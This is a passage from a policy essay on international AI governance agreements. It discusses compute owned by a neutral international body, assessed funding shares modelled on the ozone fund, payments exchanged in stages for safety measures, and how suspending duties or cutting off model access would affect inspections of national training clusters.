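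**Compute held by a third party.** An international body could own a data centre in a state that both sides trust and allocate computing time by a published rule. No single company could then cut off recipients' access. At Epoch AI's prices, 3 billion dollars would build a centre of about 79 megawatts, which would cost around 70 million dollars a year to run, excluding replacement chips. The host state could still seize the centre, and suppliers could withhold parts and software, but inspectors can monitor one large site more easily than fifty small ones.

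Recipients would want votes on how such a body allocates its compute, as they have in the ozone fund's committee. In September 2026 developing countries were asking for a greater role in shaping AI rules, according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, a Reuters report in Dunya News (2026). Some governments have already taken a small step away from the large cloud companies. Sabin (2026), in *UN agency and DFINITY launch soverign AI pilots for governments*, describes how a UN agency and a Swiss-based organisation are helping governments build AI services without them. Such pilots can make a tax office or a clinic less dependent on those companies, but they do not replace frontier chips.

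**Assessed shares.** If members spread 3 billion dollars over five years, they would owe 600 million a year in total. A country at the ozone fund's maximum share of 22 per cent would owe 132 million, which is very little for the United States. If that country refused and everyone else paid, the fund would still receive 78 per cent, enough in the earlier example even against the rival offer. Members would find it hard to agree on each country's share. China received money as a developing country under the ozone treaty, but it is now one of the two leading AI powers and would presumably have to pay. Legislatures would also have to approve the duty to pay, which could take years.

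If both sides carry out their obligations in stages, neither can lose much more than one stage if the other cheats. Suppose a giver owes 60 million dollars. If the recipient carries out all its duties first, the giver can keep all 60 million. If they instead exchange four payments of 15 million for four safety measures, each worth 25 million to the giver, the giver gains 10 million by completing each stage.

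The final stage is a weak point, because whoever acts last has nothing further to gain by keeping its promise. The ozone fund avoided this with new three-year budgets and later limits on more chemicals, so another stage always followed. Developing countries watched the fund for eight years before their first limit took effect, but waiting that long would be unsafe with a country about to train a dangerous model. Long stages suit countries with little computing power. States that host very large clusters would have to accept inspection at the start, and donors would have to pay them earlier in return.

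### What suspension would do to safety

The right to suspend its duties when payments stopped would give a recipient a remedy on paper. For most countries the threat would be empty, because their withdrawal would hardly change the risk of a catastrophe. If a state with a frontier-scale cluster expelled inspectors, the donor would notice at once, but the expulsion would also increase the risk to everyone exposed to what the cluster might produce.

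Climate and ozone damage build up over years, so governments have time to negotiate after a suspension. They may have less time with AI. The 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences let either side leave with six months' notice, and the United States gave notice in 2001. Six months is nearly as long as American AI models' lead over Chinese ones, according to one recent estimate. A developer could finish a training run while inspections were suspended, and resuming them would not erase the model.

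Negotiators could let recipients suspend only duties that do not protect other people. A country that had not received its money could stop buying exclusively from the giver's companies, charge them taxes it had agreed to waive, or withdraw its support for export controls on cheap consumer technology. It would still have to ban dangerous AI training and let inspectors stay. These suspensions would hurt the giver less than a threat to suspend safety rules, so they would need stronger backing, which money in escrow could provide. If the giver missed a payment, the neutral body would pay the recipient a penalty from the giver's deposit.

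Givers would want to suspend access too. Cutting off a hosted model might punish a government that hid a data centre, and would leave inspections in place. But it could also stop a hospital's diagnostic system and push the country towards a supplier that sets no conditions. An agreement could reduce that damage by exempting essential services, requiring notice for ordinary uses and allowing immediate cut-offs only for the accounts or machines involved in dangerous work. However, a government that knows its hospitals and tax offices will keep their access has less to lose by cheating.
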